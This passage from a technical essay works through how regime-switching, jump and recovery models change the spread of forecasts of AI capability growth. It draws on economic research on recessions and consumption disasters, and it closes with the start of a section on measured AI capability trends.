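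Ordinary trend models with correlated noise produce a smaller effect. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) models the cost of each of 53 technologies as a random walk with a constant average rate of improvement. In one version, part of each year's shock carries over into the next year only, which can at most double the variance over long horizons compared with independent shocks of the same size. Regimes with persistence f = 0.9 multiply their own contribution to that variance by (1 + f)/(1 − f) = 19. Farmer and Lafond found that their simple model described the growth of forecast errors with the horizon well enough that they did not pursue processes with longer memory. This is some evidence against very persistent regimes in technology costs, although most of their series are short and none measures AI capability.

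### Independent shocks and fixed scenarios

At zero persistence, the regime adds independent noise to each quarter's growth. Twenty quarters are enough for good and bad quarters to average out, so total growth follows a nearly symmetrical bell curve around 13.8 doublings. A forecaster could drop the regimes, raise the quarterly standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.35, and get almost the same forecast.

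As persistence approaches one, the first quarter's regime lasts for the whole forecast. Every fᵏ in the sum becomes one and the bracket becomes h². The forecast is then a mixture of two fixed scenarios, with a 90% chance of about 15 doublings and a 10% chance of about 3, each with a standard deviation of 1.3 from noise. The overall standard deviation of 3.8 describes neither scenario well. The distribution is also strongly lopsided, with a skewness of −2.2 (a bell curve has zero), compared with −0.1 at zero persistence.

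If growth never moves from one scenario to another, a set of AI scenarios with probabilities is a switching model with full persistence. Its forecast spread is too wide if disruptions eventually end. A trend with independent errors gives too narrow a spread if disruptions persist from one period to the next.

Between these limits, the distribution can take several shapes. Dekking and Kong show that the number of disrupted quarters has a single peak when persistence is zero or negative, but can have two or three when it is positive. Any extra peaks are at the ends, where all quarters are normal or all are disrupted. For 20 quarters with f = 0.9, their criterion gives two peaks. The chance of no disrupted quarters is 74%, the chance of exactly nineteen is 0.4%, and the chance of twenty is 1.7%. Noise blurs the smaller peak into a long tail of low growth, so a chart of total growth would not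 show a second peak.

When persistence is near its upper limit, a forecaster cannot tell from the data whether a change is permanent because, as Timmermann points out, a tiny chance of return produces much the same finite series as no chance at all. This matters less for a five-year forecast than for a longer one. With f = 0.98, the average disruption lasts 14 years, and the standard deviation due to regimes is 3.4 doublings after five years, compared with 3.6 in the limit. After twenty years it is 11.4 doublings, compared with 14.4 in the limit.

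### Knowing the present regime

So far the forecaster has had no information about the present quarter. The table instead assumes that the forecaster knows the present quarter's regime for certain, again with f = 0.9. It gives expected growth and, in brackets, the standard deviation due to regimes alone.

| Present regime | Next 4 quarters | Next 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 2.8 (0.7) | 13.8 (2.7) |
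| Normal | 2.9 (0.3) | 14.3 (2.0) |
| Disrupted | 1.1 (0.8) | 9.5 (4.1) |

If the present quarter is known to be normal, as it is nine times in ten, the spread for the coming year falls by more than half. The variance is the sum of the average variance that remains once the present regime is known and the variance of the two regimes' expected values. Over h quarters, these expected values differ by 0.6(f + f² + … + fʰ), which is 1.9 doublings over one year and 4.7 over five. On average, knowing the regime removes the second part, which is 68% of the regime variance over one year but only 28% over five.

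The benefit fades because the sum f + f² + … cannot exceed f/(1 − f). The variance removed therefore cannot exceed Vf²/(1 − f)², or 2.6 in this example, while the total variance keeps growing with the horizon.

Learning that a disruption is under way lowers the forecast and makes it less certain. The disruption may end next quarter or last for the full five years, which can change the outcome by up to 12 doublings. Using the same error bars at all times makes them too narrow during a disruption and too wide otherwise.

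In practice the forecaster has only a filtered probability of each regime, which can make the near-term forecast wider than if the regime were known. In the filter example, one slow quarter raised the chance of disruption from 10% to 37%. Because the two regimes imply very different growth for the coming year, the standard deviation due to regimes rose from 0.7 to 1.05 doublings. It would be 0.8 if a disruption were known to have begun.

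*Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?* (Pastor and Stambaugh, 2009) examines the same problem for investors, who do not observe the current expected return. The paper counts uncertainty about that return as one of five components of long-run variance. Variance per year is higher at a ten-year horizon than at a one-year horizon, but would be lower without this component.

### Jumps with the same frequency and average loss

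A forecaster might instead model each disruption as a one-off jump. For a fair comparison, the jumps must be as frequent as the disruptions and cause the same average loss. In the example, a new disruption begins in 0.9% of quarters (90% of quarters are normal, and 1% of those lead into a disruption). It lasts 11.1 quarters on average and reduces growth by 0.6 doublings in each, or 6.7 in all. The equivalent jump model has normal growth in every quarter and a 0.9% chance per quarter of an immediate loss of 6.7 doublings. Average growth is 0.69 doublings per quarter in both models.

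Over long horizons, rare events add variance per quarter approximately equal to their frequency times their mean squared loss. A disruption has the same chance r of ending every quarter, so its length in quarters has a geometric distribution, with mean 1/r and mean square (2 − r)/r². *On approximation of Markov binomial distributions* (2010) uses the fact that the lengths of successive stays in a two-state chain are independent and geometric. A fixed length of 1/r would have a mean square of 1/r², so disruptions of random length produce 2 − r times the variance of fixed-size jumps, or 1.91 times when r = 0.09.

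Most of the extra variance comes from long disruptions. Variance depends on the square of the loss, so one disruption of 30 quarters adds as much as nine of 10 quarters. Fixed-size jumps leave out these long disruptions. If the jumps instead have random sizes, with the same distribution as the total losses from disruptions, the jumps and the losses have the same mean square, so the long-run variance is the same too.

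This match is exact only in the limit of very rare disruptions. With the example's parameters, the long-run variance per quarter is 0.40 for fixed jumps, 0.62 for the switching model and 0.76 for random jumps. The switching model has a lower variance than random jumps because a new disruption cannot begin during an old one, so the losses are more evenly spaced. If normal quarters lead to disruptions only a tenth as often, the gap between these two variances shrinks from about 20% to 2%.

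The forecast horizon matters more than the long-run figures suggest. The table gives the standard deviation, in doublings, that disruptions or jumps contribute on their own.

| Model | 1 year | 5 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruptions of random length | 0.7 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Fixed-size jumps | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Random-size jumps | 1.7 | 3.9 | 7.8 |

A jump removes its full 6.7 doublings in the quarter it arrives, whereas a disruption can remove at most 2.4 in a year. Jumps therefore overstate the risk for the coming year, and the switching model's forecast does not become wider than even the fixed-size jump model's until a little over six years ahead. A jump model calibrated to losses over decades would give a far too wide forecast of next year's capability.

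The two models also produce different forecasts after a setback begins. In the jump model, the loss is complete after the jump, and expected growth returns at once to 13.8 doublings over five years. In the regime-switching model, most of the loss is still to come after the first quarter of a disruption, and the five-year forecast falls to 9.5. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues, 2010) criticizes earlier economic models for treating a depression or war as a single permanent drop. In the paper's model, disasters unfold over several years, so people expect conditions to get worse before they improve, and uncertainty about future consumption rises sharply when a disaster begins.

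Assumptions about the timing and permanence of losses can change a model's conclusions by large factors. Nakamura and colleagues calculate the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding stocks instead of safe assets. With the same assumptions about investors' preferences, instantaneous permanent disasters give a premium ten times as large as their model does. Part of the difference comes from the timing of the losses and part from the recoveries that follow them.

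### When recovery narrows the forecast

A recovery regime raises average growth. Whether it also makes the forecast safer depends on how large the recovery is relative to the loss.

Let X be the doublings lost in a disruption and Y the doublings regained afterwards. For rare disruptions, the long-run variance is proportional to the mean squared net loss,

E[(X − Y)²] = E[X²] − 2E[XY] + E[Y²].

In a plain Markov chain, the length of a recovery is independent of the length of the disruption before it, so E[XY] is the product of the two averages. If the average recovery regains exactly what the average disruption loses, an amount μ, then the middle term, −2E[XY], is −2μ². The length of the recovery is also geometric, so E[Y²] is close to 2μ² and nearly cancels the middle term. The series therefore returns to its old trend on average, but its variance is almost what it would have been with no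 recovery.

The table applies this formula to the disruptions in the example. Recovery growth is 1.25 doublings a quarter, as in the earlier three-regime example, where the average recovery regains half the average loss. Recoveries that last twice as long, 13.3 quarters on average, regain all of it. For simplicity, every disruption in the second and third rows leads to a recovery.

| Recovery | Average net loss | Mean squared net loss | Long-run standard deviation relative to no recovery |
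|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 84.9 | 100% |
| Independent of the loss, half regained on average | 3.3 | 61.0 | 85% |
| Independent of the loss, all regained on average | 0 | 81.6 | 98% |
| Complete after half of disruptions, none after the rest | 3.3 | 42.4 | 71% |
| Half of every loss | 3.3 | 21.2 | 50% |
| All of every loss | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A modest recovery that is independent of the size of the loss can slightly reduce the spread, because it offsets part of the typical loss while adding little randomness. Large reductions occur only when bigger losses lead to bigger recoveries. If every disruption is followed by a recovery of a share c of its loss X, the net loss is (1 − c)X and the standard deviation falls by the same share.

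In *Disasters and Recoveries*, Gourio (2007) builds this link into a model of consumption. In the period after a disaster, consumption has a fixed probability of rising by exactly the amount it fell. The fourth row of the table corresponds to a probability of one half. Gourio motivates the link with standard growth theory, in which destroying capital leads to high investment that brings output back towards its old path.

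A forecaster who assumes that AI progress will catch up after a disruption should identify something needed for progress that accumulates during the disruption. If a chip shortage stops large training runs but researchers keep finding better algorithms, a longer shortage leaves a larger stock of unused ideas, and growth afterwards should be faster or last longer. If a disruption closes laboratories and scatters their staff, nothing accumulates.

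To simulate catch-up, the program needs a third regime and must also track the gap that disruptions have left between the series and its old trend. One simple rule adds a tenth of that gap to each quarter's growth. In the example, the standard deviation of the gap then levels off at 1.3 doublings, whereas without catch-up it is 2.7 after five years and 6.6 after twenty. The rule does not correct for ordinary noise, so the effects of that noise still accumulate.

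Catch-up also affects near-term forecasts less. A disruption that begins in the fourth year of a five-year forecast will usually not have ended by the fifth, so a complete recovery in the seventh year does not change the forecast.

### From doublings to dates

Many forecasts concern the date when AI reaches a threshold. The usual shortcut for estimating the spread of that date is to divide the standard deviation in doublings by the average growth rate. This works when growth is steady but fails when regimes persist.

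As persistence approaches one, a threshold 15 doublings away has two possible arrival dates, leaving noise aside. There is a 90% chance that the series reaches it after five years of normal growth, and a 10% chance that it takes 25 years, because 15 doublings at the disrupted rate of 0.15 a quarter take 100 quarters. The standard deviation of the date is therefore six years. The shortcut gives only 5.2 quarters, or 1.3 years, because it divides a standard deviation of 3.6 doublings by the average growth rate of 0.69 doublings a quarter. This understates the spread because a disrupted series has to make up its shortfall at the disrupted rate, which is much slower than the average.

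For intermediate persistence, a forecaster would normally simulate many futures and record when each one crosses the threshold. Without noise, the chance of crossing after a given date can also be calculated directly, because the series never falls. The series crosses after quarter h if its total growth by then is below 15, which happens when the first h quarters include more than (0.75h − 15)/0.6 disrupted ones. For example, it takes longer than seven years if more than 10 of the first 28 quarters are disrupted, which has a 10% chance when f = 0.9. The table applies the same calculation to other dates, starting from the long-run regime probabilities.

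| Persistence | Median arrival (years) | Chance later than 6 years | Chance later than 10 years | 95th percentile (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 3% | Under 0.1% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 12% | Under 0.1% | 6.75 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 16% | 3% | 9 |
| Approaching 1 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 25 |

Greater persistence makes the median date slightly earlier and the late dates much later, because it concentrates the disrupted quarters in fewer histories and leaves the others undisturbed. The chance of arrival taking more than six years is highest at intermediate persistence, when disruptions are long enough to cause a serious delay but common enough to affect many histories.

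Noise would shift the date by roughly half a year in either direction, and nothing else in this model can make it earlier than five years. A symmetrical range such as "five years, plus or minus two" therefore misrepresents the risk. A median and a high percentile describe it better.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

All these figures treat the parameters as known. Estimating them adds another source of spread, which can grow faster with the horizon than any of the others.

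Pastor and Stambaugh illustrate this with the simplest case, in which returns are independent but their average μ is unknown. The variance over k periods is

kσ² + k²Var(μ).

The second term grows with the square of the horizon because any error in the estimated average recurs in every period. Farmer and Lafond derive the corresponding rule for technology forecasts. If m past changes are used to estimate the average, the squared error h periods ahead is roughly proportional to h + h²/m. With 28 past quarterly changes and a forecast 20 quarters ahead, this is 20 + 14.3, so uncertainty about the trend raises the variance by about 70%, even without any disruptions.

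By contrast, uncertainty about the chance of entering a disruption does not widen the forecast in this example. After 28 uneventful quarters, the two forecasters with different priors put this chance at 0.8% and 3.9% a quarter. Starting from a normal quarter, with other parameters as before, the first expects 14.4 doublings over five years, with a standard deviation of 1.8 from regimes. The second expects 12.5, with a standard deviation of 3.2. Giving the two estimates equal weight produces a standard deviation of 2.7, the same as using their midpoint of 2.35%.

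Averaging over uncertain entry rates therefore makes the spread here barely wider than using the average rate alone, because most five-year histories contain at most one disruption and the overall chance of one depends mainly on the average rate. The choice of that average still matters a great deal, as the gap between 1.8 and 3.2 shows. Uncertainty about the entry rate becomes important over longer horizons. The two rates imply long-run growth of 0.70 and 0.57 doublings a quarter, a difference of more than 10 doublings over twenty years.

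Uncertainty about how quickly disruptions end matters sooner. Suppose a disruption's chance of ending each quarter is equally likely to be 5% or 13%. Its expected length is 20 quarters at the lower rate and 7.7 at the higher, for an average of 13.8. Using the average rate of 9% would give only 11.1 quarters. The longer a disruption lasts, the more likely it is that the lower rate applies. If it has not ended after eight quarterly chances to do so, the probability of the 5% rate rises to two in three, and the expected time remaining rises to 15.9 quarters.

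Stock market research suggests how large the combined effect of such uncertainties can be. Using 206 years of American data, Pastor and Stambaugh find that the variance of returns per year is 21% to 53% higher over thirty years than over one. Returns tend to recover after bad years, which lowers the long-run variance considerably, but uncertainty about present and future expected returns and about the parameters outweighs this effect. *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks* cites Pettenuzzo and Timmermann's finding that allowing for future structural breaks significantly raises the long-run variance.

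Each draw of the transition probabilities has to stay fixed for an entire simulated future. If the forecaster drew new ones every quarter, high and low draws would cancel out within each future, and the forecast would be too narrow.

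## What recessions and economic disasters show

Economics has the longest record on which anyone has estimated switching models. Researchers have fitted them to data on American output from the early 1950s onward and on consumption in two dozen countries from 1890 onward. These series contain many downturns that have ended, so researchers can use them to estimate how long bad regimes last and how much of the loss is made up by later growth. The results also show how much these estimates can change with the data or the model.

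### The cost of an American recession

In Hamilton's 1989 model of American output from 1952 to 1984, growth averages 1.16% a quarter in expansions and −0.36% in recessions. An expansion has a 90.5% chance of continuing into the next quarter and a recession has a 75.5% chance, so expansions last 10.5 quarters on average and recessions about four. Hamilton associates a typical recession with a permanent 3% drop in the level of output.

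The other estimates reproduce this figure. Persistence is 0.905 + 0.755 − 1 = 0.66, and the gap between the two growth rates is 1.52 percentage points. From next quarter on, an economy now in recession will on average fall behind one that is still expanding by a further

1.52 × (0.66 + 0.66² + …) = 1.52 × 0.66/0.34,

or about 3%. The expanding economy in this comparison will have recessions of its own later. Compared with uninterrupted expansion, an average recession costs 4.1 quarters × 1.52, or 6.2%, which is twice as much. Anyone who borrows a loss from this literature has to check which comparison it uses.

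The loss is permanent largely by assumption. The model has a single growth rate for expansions, so output never grows faster after a recession to catch up.

In his 2016 survey, Hamilton uses the official recession dates to calculate average growth of 4.5% a year in expansions, close to the 1989 figure, and a staying probability of 0.95. He gets very similar values when he ignores those dates and fits the model by maximum likelihood to the output data alone, so the two regimes can be identified without the dating committee's judgement. But a staying probability of 0.95 means that expansions last 20 quarters on average, nearly twice the 1989 estimate. Covering more years and using a model without lag terms was enough to produce this difference.

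The recession probabilities that Econbrowser has published since 2005 are good evidence that the method works in practice, because each used only the output data available at the time and has not been revised since. For earlier recessions, Hamilton and Marcelle Chauvet used old data releases to reconstruct what the model would have shown, which is a weaker test because they already knew how those recessions had turned out. In both cases the model succeeded in identifying recessions one quarter late, which is not evidence that it can predict when a recession will start.

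Boldin's three likelihood peaks, all from revised output data for 1952 to 1984, imply very different recessions. The loss in the table is the average length of a recession multiplied by the gap between the two growth rates.

| Peak | Growth in recession (% a quarter) | Growth in expansion (% a quarter) | Average recession (quarters) | Average expansion (quarters) | Loss per recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
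| Close to Hamilton's estimates | −0.31 | 1.14 | 4.0 | 11 | 5.9% |
| Short, deep recessions | −1.57 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 26 | 3.1% |
| One-quarter recessions | −2.09 | 0.81 | 1.0 | 39 | 2.9% |

A recession that never lasts more than one quarter is effectively a one-off jump. Likelihoods computed from more than thirty years of quarterly US data were therefore not enough on their own to determine whether US recessions were regimes or jumps.

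Later data were more useful for choosing between the versions. Boldin applied the parameters from the first row, which he had estimated on data ending in 1984, to the years up to 1994. This version identified the mild recession of 1990–91, and the other two did not. When he re-estimated the one-quarter version on the longer sample, it identified only three recession quarters in four decades, one each in 1958, 1974 and 1980. These results favour the version with persistent regimes more strongly than the small differences in likelihood count against it.

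### Catch-up after recessions

Boldin's three-regime model can represent a recovery because it splits expansions into a rapid phase, when output grows 1.70% a quarter, and a normal phase, when it grows 0.66%. In recessions, output shrinks 0.48% a quarter. The regimes follow a fixed order, from recession to rapid growth to normal growth and back to recession.

These estimates imply that output recovers most of the loss. If one ignores the lag terms, the average recession lasts 4.2 quarters and leaves output 4.8% below its normal growth path. The average rapid phase lasts four quarters and regains 4.2%. The two-regime model treats the whole loss as permanent, while a three-regime model of much the same data treats nearly nine tenths of it as temporary.

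The growth rates were fairly stable across four sample periods, with growth in the rapid phase staying between 1.66% and 1.83% a quarter. But to get sensible results, Boldin had to impose the fixed order and restrict how the normal phase ends. He also rejected a higher peak in the likelihood because some regimes there had implausibly little noise. The fixed order sends every recession into the rapid phase, so the model cannot show how often a recovery fails to happen.

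Another approach makes recovery depend directly on the recession before it, which a plain third regime does not do. Piger, Morley and Kim (2005), in *Nonlinearity and the permanent effects of recessions*, model a bounce-back in the level of American output and tie it to the hidden regime, where earlier studies had used recession dummies or thresholds. To take invented numbers, if each quarter of recession added 0.2 percentage points to growth in each of the following six quarters, it would contribute 1.2% to the recovery, and a four-quarter recession would produce twice the recovery of a two-quarter one.

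In American data, deeper recessions appear to lead to stronger recoveries. Morley and Piger found that certain switching models reproduce both this strong tendency and the fast growth that follows recessions. A forecaster needs this tendency to hold before letting recovery narrow a long-range forecast by much.

Unemployment recovers more slowly than output. In *What's Real About the Business Cycle?*, Hamilton (2005) fitted three regimes to monthly American unemployment from 1948 to 2004: normal, mild recession and severe recession. In this model, unemployment that starts at 3% rises to 5.4% after a year of mild recession, but unemployment that starts at 6% falls by only 0.6 percentage points in the first year of a normal regime. Output can thus rebound quickly while jobs in the same economy recover slowly, and in AI, installed compute could likewise rebound quickly while capability recovers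 slowly.

In Hamilton's estimates, the economy also never moves directly between the normal and severe regimes. A mild recession lasts 4.5 months on average, then either becomes severe, with a probability of about one in three, or ends. A forecaster who sees a stall as the mild form of an AI disruption could use this structure, in which a stall either ends or deepens.

### Whether long recessions are likelier to end

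Kim and Nelson (1998), in *Business Cycle Turning Points, a New Coincident Index*, tested whether a regime becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. They combined monthly American figures for industrial production, personal income, sales and payroll employment from 1960 to 1995 into one hidden index, whose average growth switches between recession and boom. They assigned a prior probability to the hypothesis that a regime's duration doesn't affect its chance of ending, then updated that probability using Gibbs sampling.

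The probability of no effect fell from a prior of 50% to between 3% and 7% for recessions, depending on the other priors. For booms, it ended between 28% and 67%. Recessions therefore seem more likely to end the longer they last, as Durland and McCurdy had found from output alone, but the question remains open for booms.

The test behind this result allowed a recession's chance of ending to rise as it went on but never to fall, and the sample contains only six official recessions. Boldin's three-regime estimates weakly suggest the opposite, since the chance of another quarter of recession is 0.64 after two quarters and 0.71 after that. For AI, the cause of a disruption is a better guide than either result to whether it becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts. Governments and central banks act to end recessions, but nobody has a comparable duty to end a slowdown in AI. If governments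 had deliberately imposed the slowdown, they would be acting to prolong it.

Kim and Nelson's inferred recessions matched the official dates much better when they used all four of their data series than when they used industrial production alone. With all four, replacing the informative priors on the transition probabilities with vague ones hardly changed the inferred dates. But it widened the 95% range for the monthly chance of staying in recession to between 0.33 and 0.94, which corresponds to average recessions of 1.5 to 16 months. Using several series can therefore identify past disruptions quite reliably but still leave the length of the next one very uncertain.

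### The disaster gap

Wars and depressions resemble a severe AI disruption more closely than ordinary recessions do. Nakamura and colleagues estimated the most detailed model of these disasters, using 2,685 annual observations of consumption from 24 countries. The series begin between 1890 and 1914 and run to 2006. The researchers included a country only if it had unbroken data from before the First World War, because series that start or stop due to a disaster would bias the estimates.

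The model divides the logarithm of consumption into potential consumption x, a disaster gap z and ordinary noise. The disaster gap is the part of the shortfall that will eventually close. Let I equal one in a disaster year and zero in any other year. Leaving out the smaller noise terms,

x(t) = x(t−1) + μ + Iθ,

z(t) = ρz(t−1) + I(φ − θ).

Here μ is normal trend growth, θ is the permanent change that a year of disaster makes to potential consumption, and φ is the disaster's immediate effect on actual consumption. The second equation subtracts θ so that the permanent damage does not lower actual consumption at once. In the first year of a disaster, the two changes add up to θ + φ − θ, which is φ. After that, a share ρ of the gap remains from one year to the next.

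The average estimates are φ = −0.111, θ = −0.025 and ρ = 0.50. A disaster has a 0.835 chance of continuing into the next year, so disasters last six years on average, with a median of four. Putting these values into the two equations gives the path of a typical six-year disaster.

| Year | Potential consumption (log change from old trend) | Disaster gap (log) | Consumption relative to old trend |
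|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025 | −0.086 | −11% |
| 2 | −0.050 | −0.129 | −16% |
| 4 | −0.100 | −0.161 | −23% |
| 6 (last disaster year) | −0.150 | −0.169 | −27% |
| 7 | −0.150 | −0.085 | −21% |
| 8 | −0.150 | −0.042 | −17% |
| 10 | −0.150 | −0.011 | −15% |
| Long run | −0.150 | 0 | −14% |

Half of the gap closes every year, so it almost stops widening after the fourth year of a disaster, while the damage to potential consumption keeps growing at a constant rate. A larger share of the loss is therefore permanent in longer disasters. In logarithms, about a quarter of the maximum loss is permanent after a one-year disaster, about half after a six-year disaster and more than two thirds after a fifteen-year disaster. A switching model with a plain recovery regime would miss this pattern.

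Nakamura and colleagues suggest that temporary damage could come from destroyed buildings, government spending that crowds out consumption, or a weak financial system, and permanent damage from lost research time and harmful changes in institutions. An AI disruption that stops research would then belong mainly in θ, the permanent part, and one that destroys data centres mainly in φ, the temporary part. Recovery in consumption may therefore be too optimistic a guide to recovery in AI capability.

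#### Variation between disasters

Outcomes vary widely around these averages. In a single disaster year, the standard deviation of θ is 0.121, nearly five times the size of its mean. Nakamura and colleagues identify 53 disaster episodes. In 13 of them, a quarter or less of the maximum loss was permanent, and after five of those 13, estimated long-run consumption was higher than it would have been without the disaster. In seven others, more than three quarters of the maximum loss was permanent.

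French consumption fell 56% below trend in the Second World War and ended up only 7% below it. South Korea's fell by a similar 58% in a disaster that the model dates from 1940 to 1960, and 48% proved permanent. Anyone forecasting during either disaster would have needed a range wide enough to include both outcomes.

#### Frequency

A country has a 2.8% chance of entering a disaster in any year. Nakamura and colleagues calculate this from a 3.7% yearly chance that a world disaster begins, a 62% chance that a given country then enters a disaster too, and a 0.6% chance that a country enters one on its own in a year when no world disaster begins.

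The episodes are far from independent. Forty-five of the 53 began around the start of the First World War, the Great Depression or the Second World War. The panel thus contains many observations of how disasters develop, but only three world disasters from which to estimate how often world disasters occur. As a result, the staying probability of 0.835 has a standard deviation of 0.027, about 3% of its value, whereas the 3.7% chance of a world disaster has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, over 40% of its value.

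The United States has had no disaster since the 1930s by these estimates, but this is weak evidence that it is safer than other countries. Nakamura and colleagues calculate that a randomly chosen country has a 12% chance of going 72 years without a disaster, and that there is a 60% chance of at least one country in 24 doing so.

#### An earlier set of estimates

Nakamura and colleagues summarised a version of the same project in 2008, and its estimates were very different.

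| | 2008 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering a disaster (a year) | 3.5% | 2.8% |
| Chance of staying in one (a year) | 47% | 83.5% |
| Average length | 1.9 years | 6.1 years |
| Chance of lasting more than four years | 5% | 49% |
| Average fall in consumption | 19% | About 30% |
| Share of the fall that lasts | About two thirds | About half |

The difference between the two staying probabilities is more than thirteen times the standard deviation reported in the later version. That standard deviation measures only the uncertainty within one model and one dataset, and the choice of model and data evidently mattered far more. The estimated long-run loss, which is how far consumption ends up below its old trend, changed much less, from about 13% (two thirds of 19%) to 14%. The two versions differ more in their estimates of how deep consumption falls and how long the disaster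 lasts.

The disagreement about how long disruptions last is more serious for a five-year AI forecast than for a twenty-year one. A two-year disruption would usually be over within five years and a six-year one would not, whereas over twenty years the lasting loss matters most.

### Jump or regime in the equity premium

Nakamura and colleagues also separate the effects of timing and recovery on the tenfold difference in the equity premium. They chose a level of risk aversion at which investors facing the estimated disasters demand an extra 4.8% a year for holding stocks, which matches the historical figure after an adjustment for company debt. They then kept risk aversion fixed and changed the disasters.

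Without disasters, the premium is only 0.5%. If disasters unfold over several years but consumption never recovers, it doubles to 10%. If the permanent loss also arrives in a single year, the premium rises to 47%. Compressing the loss into one year has a larger effect than removing the recovery. In a sudden disaster, the stock market crashes exactly when consumption is lowest, whereas in a slow one it crashes years before the trough. People in a slow disaster also want to save because they expect worse to come, which supports share prices.

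This factor of ten does not apply to the spread of an AI forecast. The premium depends on how much investors dislike the very worst outcomes, and small changes in those outcomes change it a lot. A forecast range does not give extreme outcomes this extra weight.

A jump model can also reproduce the 4.8% premium, but Nakamura and colleagues find that this requires a one-off fall in consumption of 27%, at the same frequency of 2.8% a year. The average lasting loss is only half as large, so setting the jump equal to that loss would give the wrong premium. A jump size chosen to match the premium may also give the wrong forecast of consumption three years into a disaster.

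### Losses that never come back

Other studies find much less recovery. Nakamura and colleagues cite Valerie Cerra and Sweta Saxena (2008), who studied output in 190 countries from 1960 to 2001. They found no recovery after financial crises or political shocks and partial recovery after civil wars. Cerra and Saxena's data exclude the world wars and the Great Depression, which account for most of the disasters in the consumption study.

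The two findings are easier to reconcile if recovery depends on the cause of the loss. Some of the later episodes in the consumption data fit Cerra and Saxena's pattern. South Korean consumption fell 23% below trend after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, with a permanent loss of 18%. Chile's fell by 58% during the upheavals of the 1970s and early 1980s, and nearly all of that loss was permanent. Argentina, however, regained almost everything after its default in the early 2000s, so the cause affects the chance of recovery but does not determine whether it happens.

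The odds can also change over time. American output never returned to its earlier projected path after the recession of 2007–09. In *Why Has the U.S. Economy Stagnated Since the Great Recession?*, Eo and Morley (2017) asked whether the recession had done lasting damage, output was slow to recover, or trend growth had fallen for other reasons. They developed a switching model with two types of recession. L-shaped recessions permanently lower the level of output, while U-shaped recessions are followed by a full recovery.

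Ahn and Eo (2025), in *Hysteresis and the Role of Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity*, applied this model to employment in each American state from 1960 to 2023. They used states because national recessions are too rare to show what makes a loss permanent. U-shaped recessions became less common after the 1990s, although the model classifies the sharp COVID-19 recession as U-shaped. Recessions were more likely to be L-shaped in states where more workers' wages stayed exactly the same during downturns, which suggests that employers cut jobs because they could not cut pay.

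A forecaster of AI could likewise split the disrupted regime into two versions, one that leads to recovery and one that does not, and set their relative probability based on what caused the disruption. A collapse in investment looks more like a financial crisis, and the loss of a chip factory looks more like war damage, so the economic record gives some reason to expect less catch-up after an investment collapse.

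### Shifts in long-run growth

Recessions and disasters interrupt a trend, but the trend itself can also change. Nakamura and colleagues gave each country three rates of trend growth in consumption, because many countries grew exceptionally fast for about 25 years after the Second World War. The median rate was 1.5% a year before 1946, 2.9% from 1946 to 1972, and 1.9% from 1973.

Such shifts can reduce consumption more than a disaster does. Suppose a forecaster in 1972 had assumed that growth would stay at 2.9% a year until 2006, while actual growth was 1.9%. Consumption in 2006 would have been 28% below the forecast, twice the lasting loss from a typical disaster, even though there was no war or depression in that period.

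The model treats these changes as permanent breaks at dates chosen with hindsight, and its investors assume that no more breaks will follow. Trend growth could instead follow a Markov chain with slow and fast regimes. But the three periods contain only two switches, and both affected most countries at about the same time, so the data would provide almost no evidence of how often to expect another.

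The evidence is against reading the fast growth after 1945 as a recovery regime. Nakamura and colleagues found no general tendency for trend growth to rise or fall after disasters. Rapid growth followed the Second World War in many countries but did not follow the First World War or the Great Depression. The disaster gap also closes too quickly to explain 25 years of fast growth, since at the estimated rate less than a tenth of the gap remains after four years.

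### What a forecaster of AI can borrow

The sizes of these losses can't be applied directly to AI. A lasting fall of 14% is about 0.2 doublings. AI that doubles three times a year makes that up in less than a month, while consumption growing at 2% a year needs more than seven years. Measuring losses in years of normal growth corrects for this difference in growth rates, but the losses still aren't comparable, because consumption falls in a disaster and AI capability rarely does. At the trough of a typical disaster, after only six years, consumption is 16 years of normal growth behind its old trend. A complete halt in AI progress puts capability one year further behind trend for each year it lasts.

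The panel has no real equivalent in AI either. Nakamura and colleagues pooled data from 24 countries by assuming that disasters have the same frequency, persistence and size distribution everywhere. They call this a strong assumption, and made it because each country has so few disasters. One could in principle pool AI companies, much as Ahn and Eo pooled states. But leading developers adopt one another's methods and depend on the same few chip suppliers, so a blockade would affect them all together. Data from ten companies would then be ten observations of one event, which would help to estimate how a disruption develops but would hardly help to estimate how often disruptions occur.

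The warning about quiet periods does apply to AI. If AI entered disruptions as rarely as countries enter economic disasters, at 2.8% a year, there would be an 82% chance of no disruption in seven years. The smooth record since 2019 therefore fits that rate almost as well as it fits a rate of zero.

Economic estimates are most useful as a check on the assumed length of disruptions. In Hamilton's 1989 estimates, a recession has a 0.755 probability of continuing into the next quarter. For economic disasters, the annual estimates convert to quarterly probabilities of 0.83 in the 2008 version and 0.956 in the later one. The 0.91 used in the earlier worked examples is within this range, but the ends of the range imply average disruptions of one year and nearly six years. If a tenth of all quarters are disrupted and the other parameters stay as before, the standard deviation that regimes add to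 a five-year forecast is 1.9 doublings at the low end and 3.1 at the high end. A forecaster who relies on economic history for this parameter should therefore run the forecast at both ends and publish both results.

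## What measurements of AI capability show

The record of AI capability is much shorter than the economic one, and few researchers have tested it for changes in growth rate. To support a switching model, a series must have growth rates that differ by more than noise can explain, and at least one of those rates must recur. There is good evidence of different rates in the AI series, but every well-supported change so far has been an acceleration, and none has reversed.

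### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues have the broadest data, with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted a trend with one change of slope to the frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model when released. The best-fitting date for the change was April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before then and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. At the paper's conversion rate, that is an increase from 1.9 to 3.7 doublings of time horizon a year.

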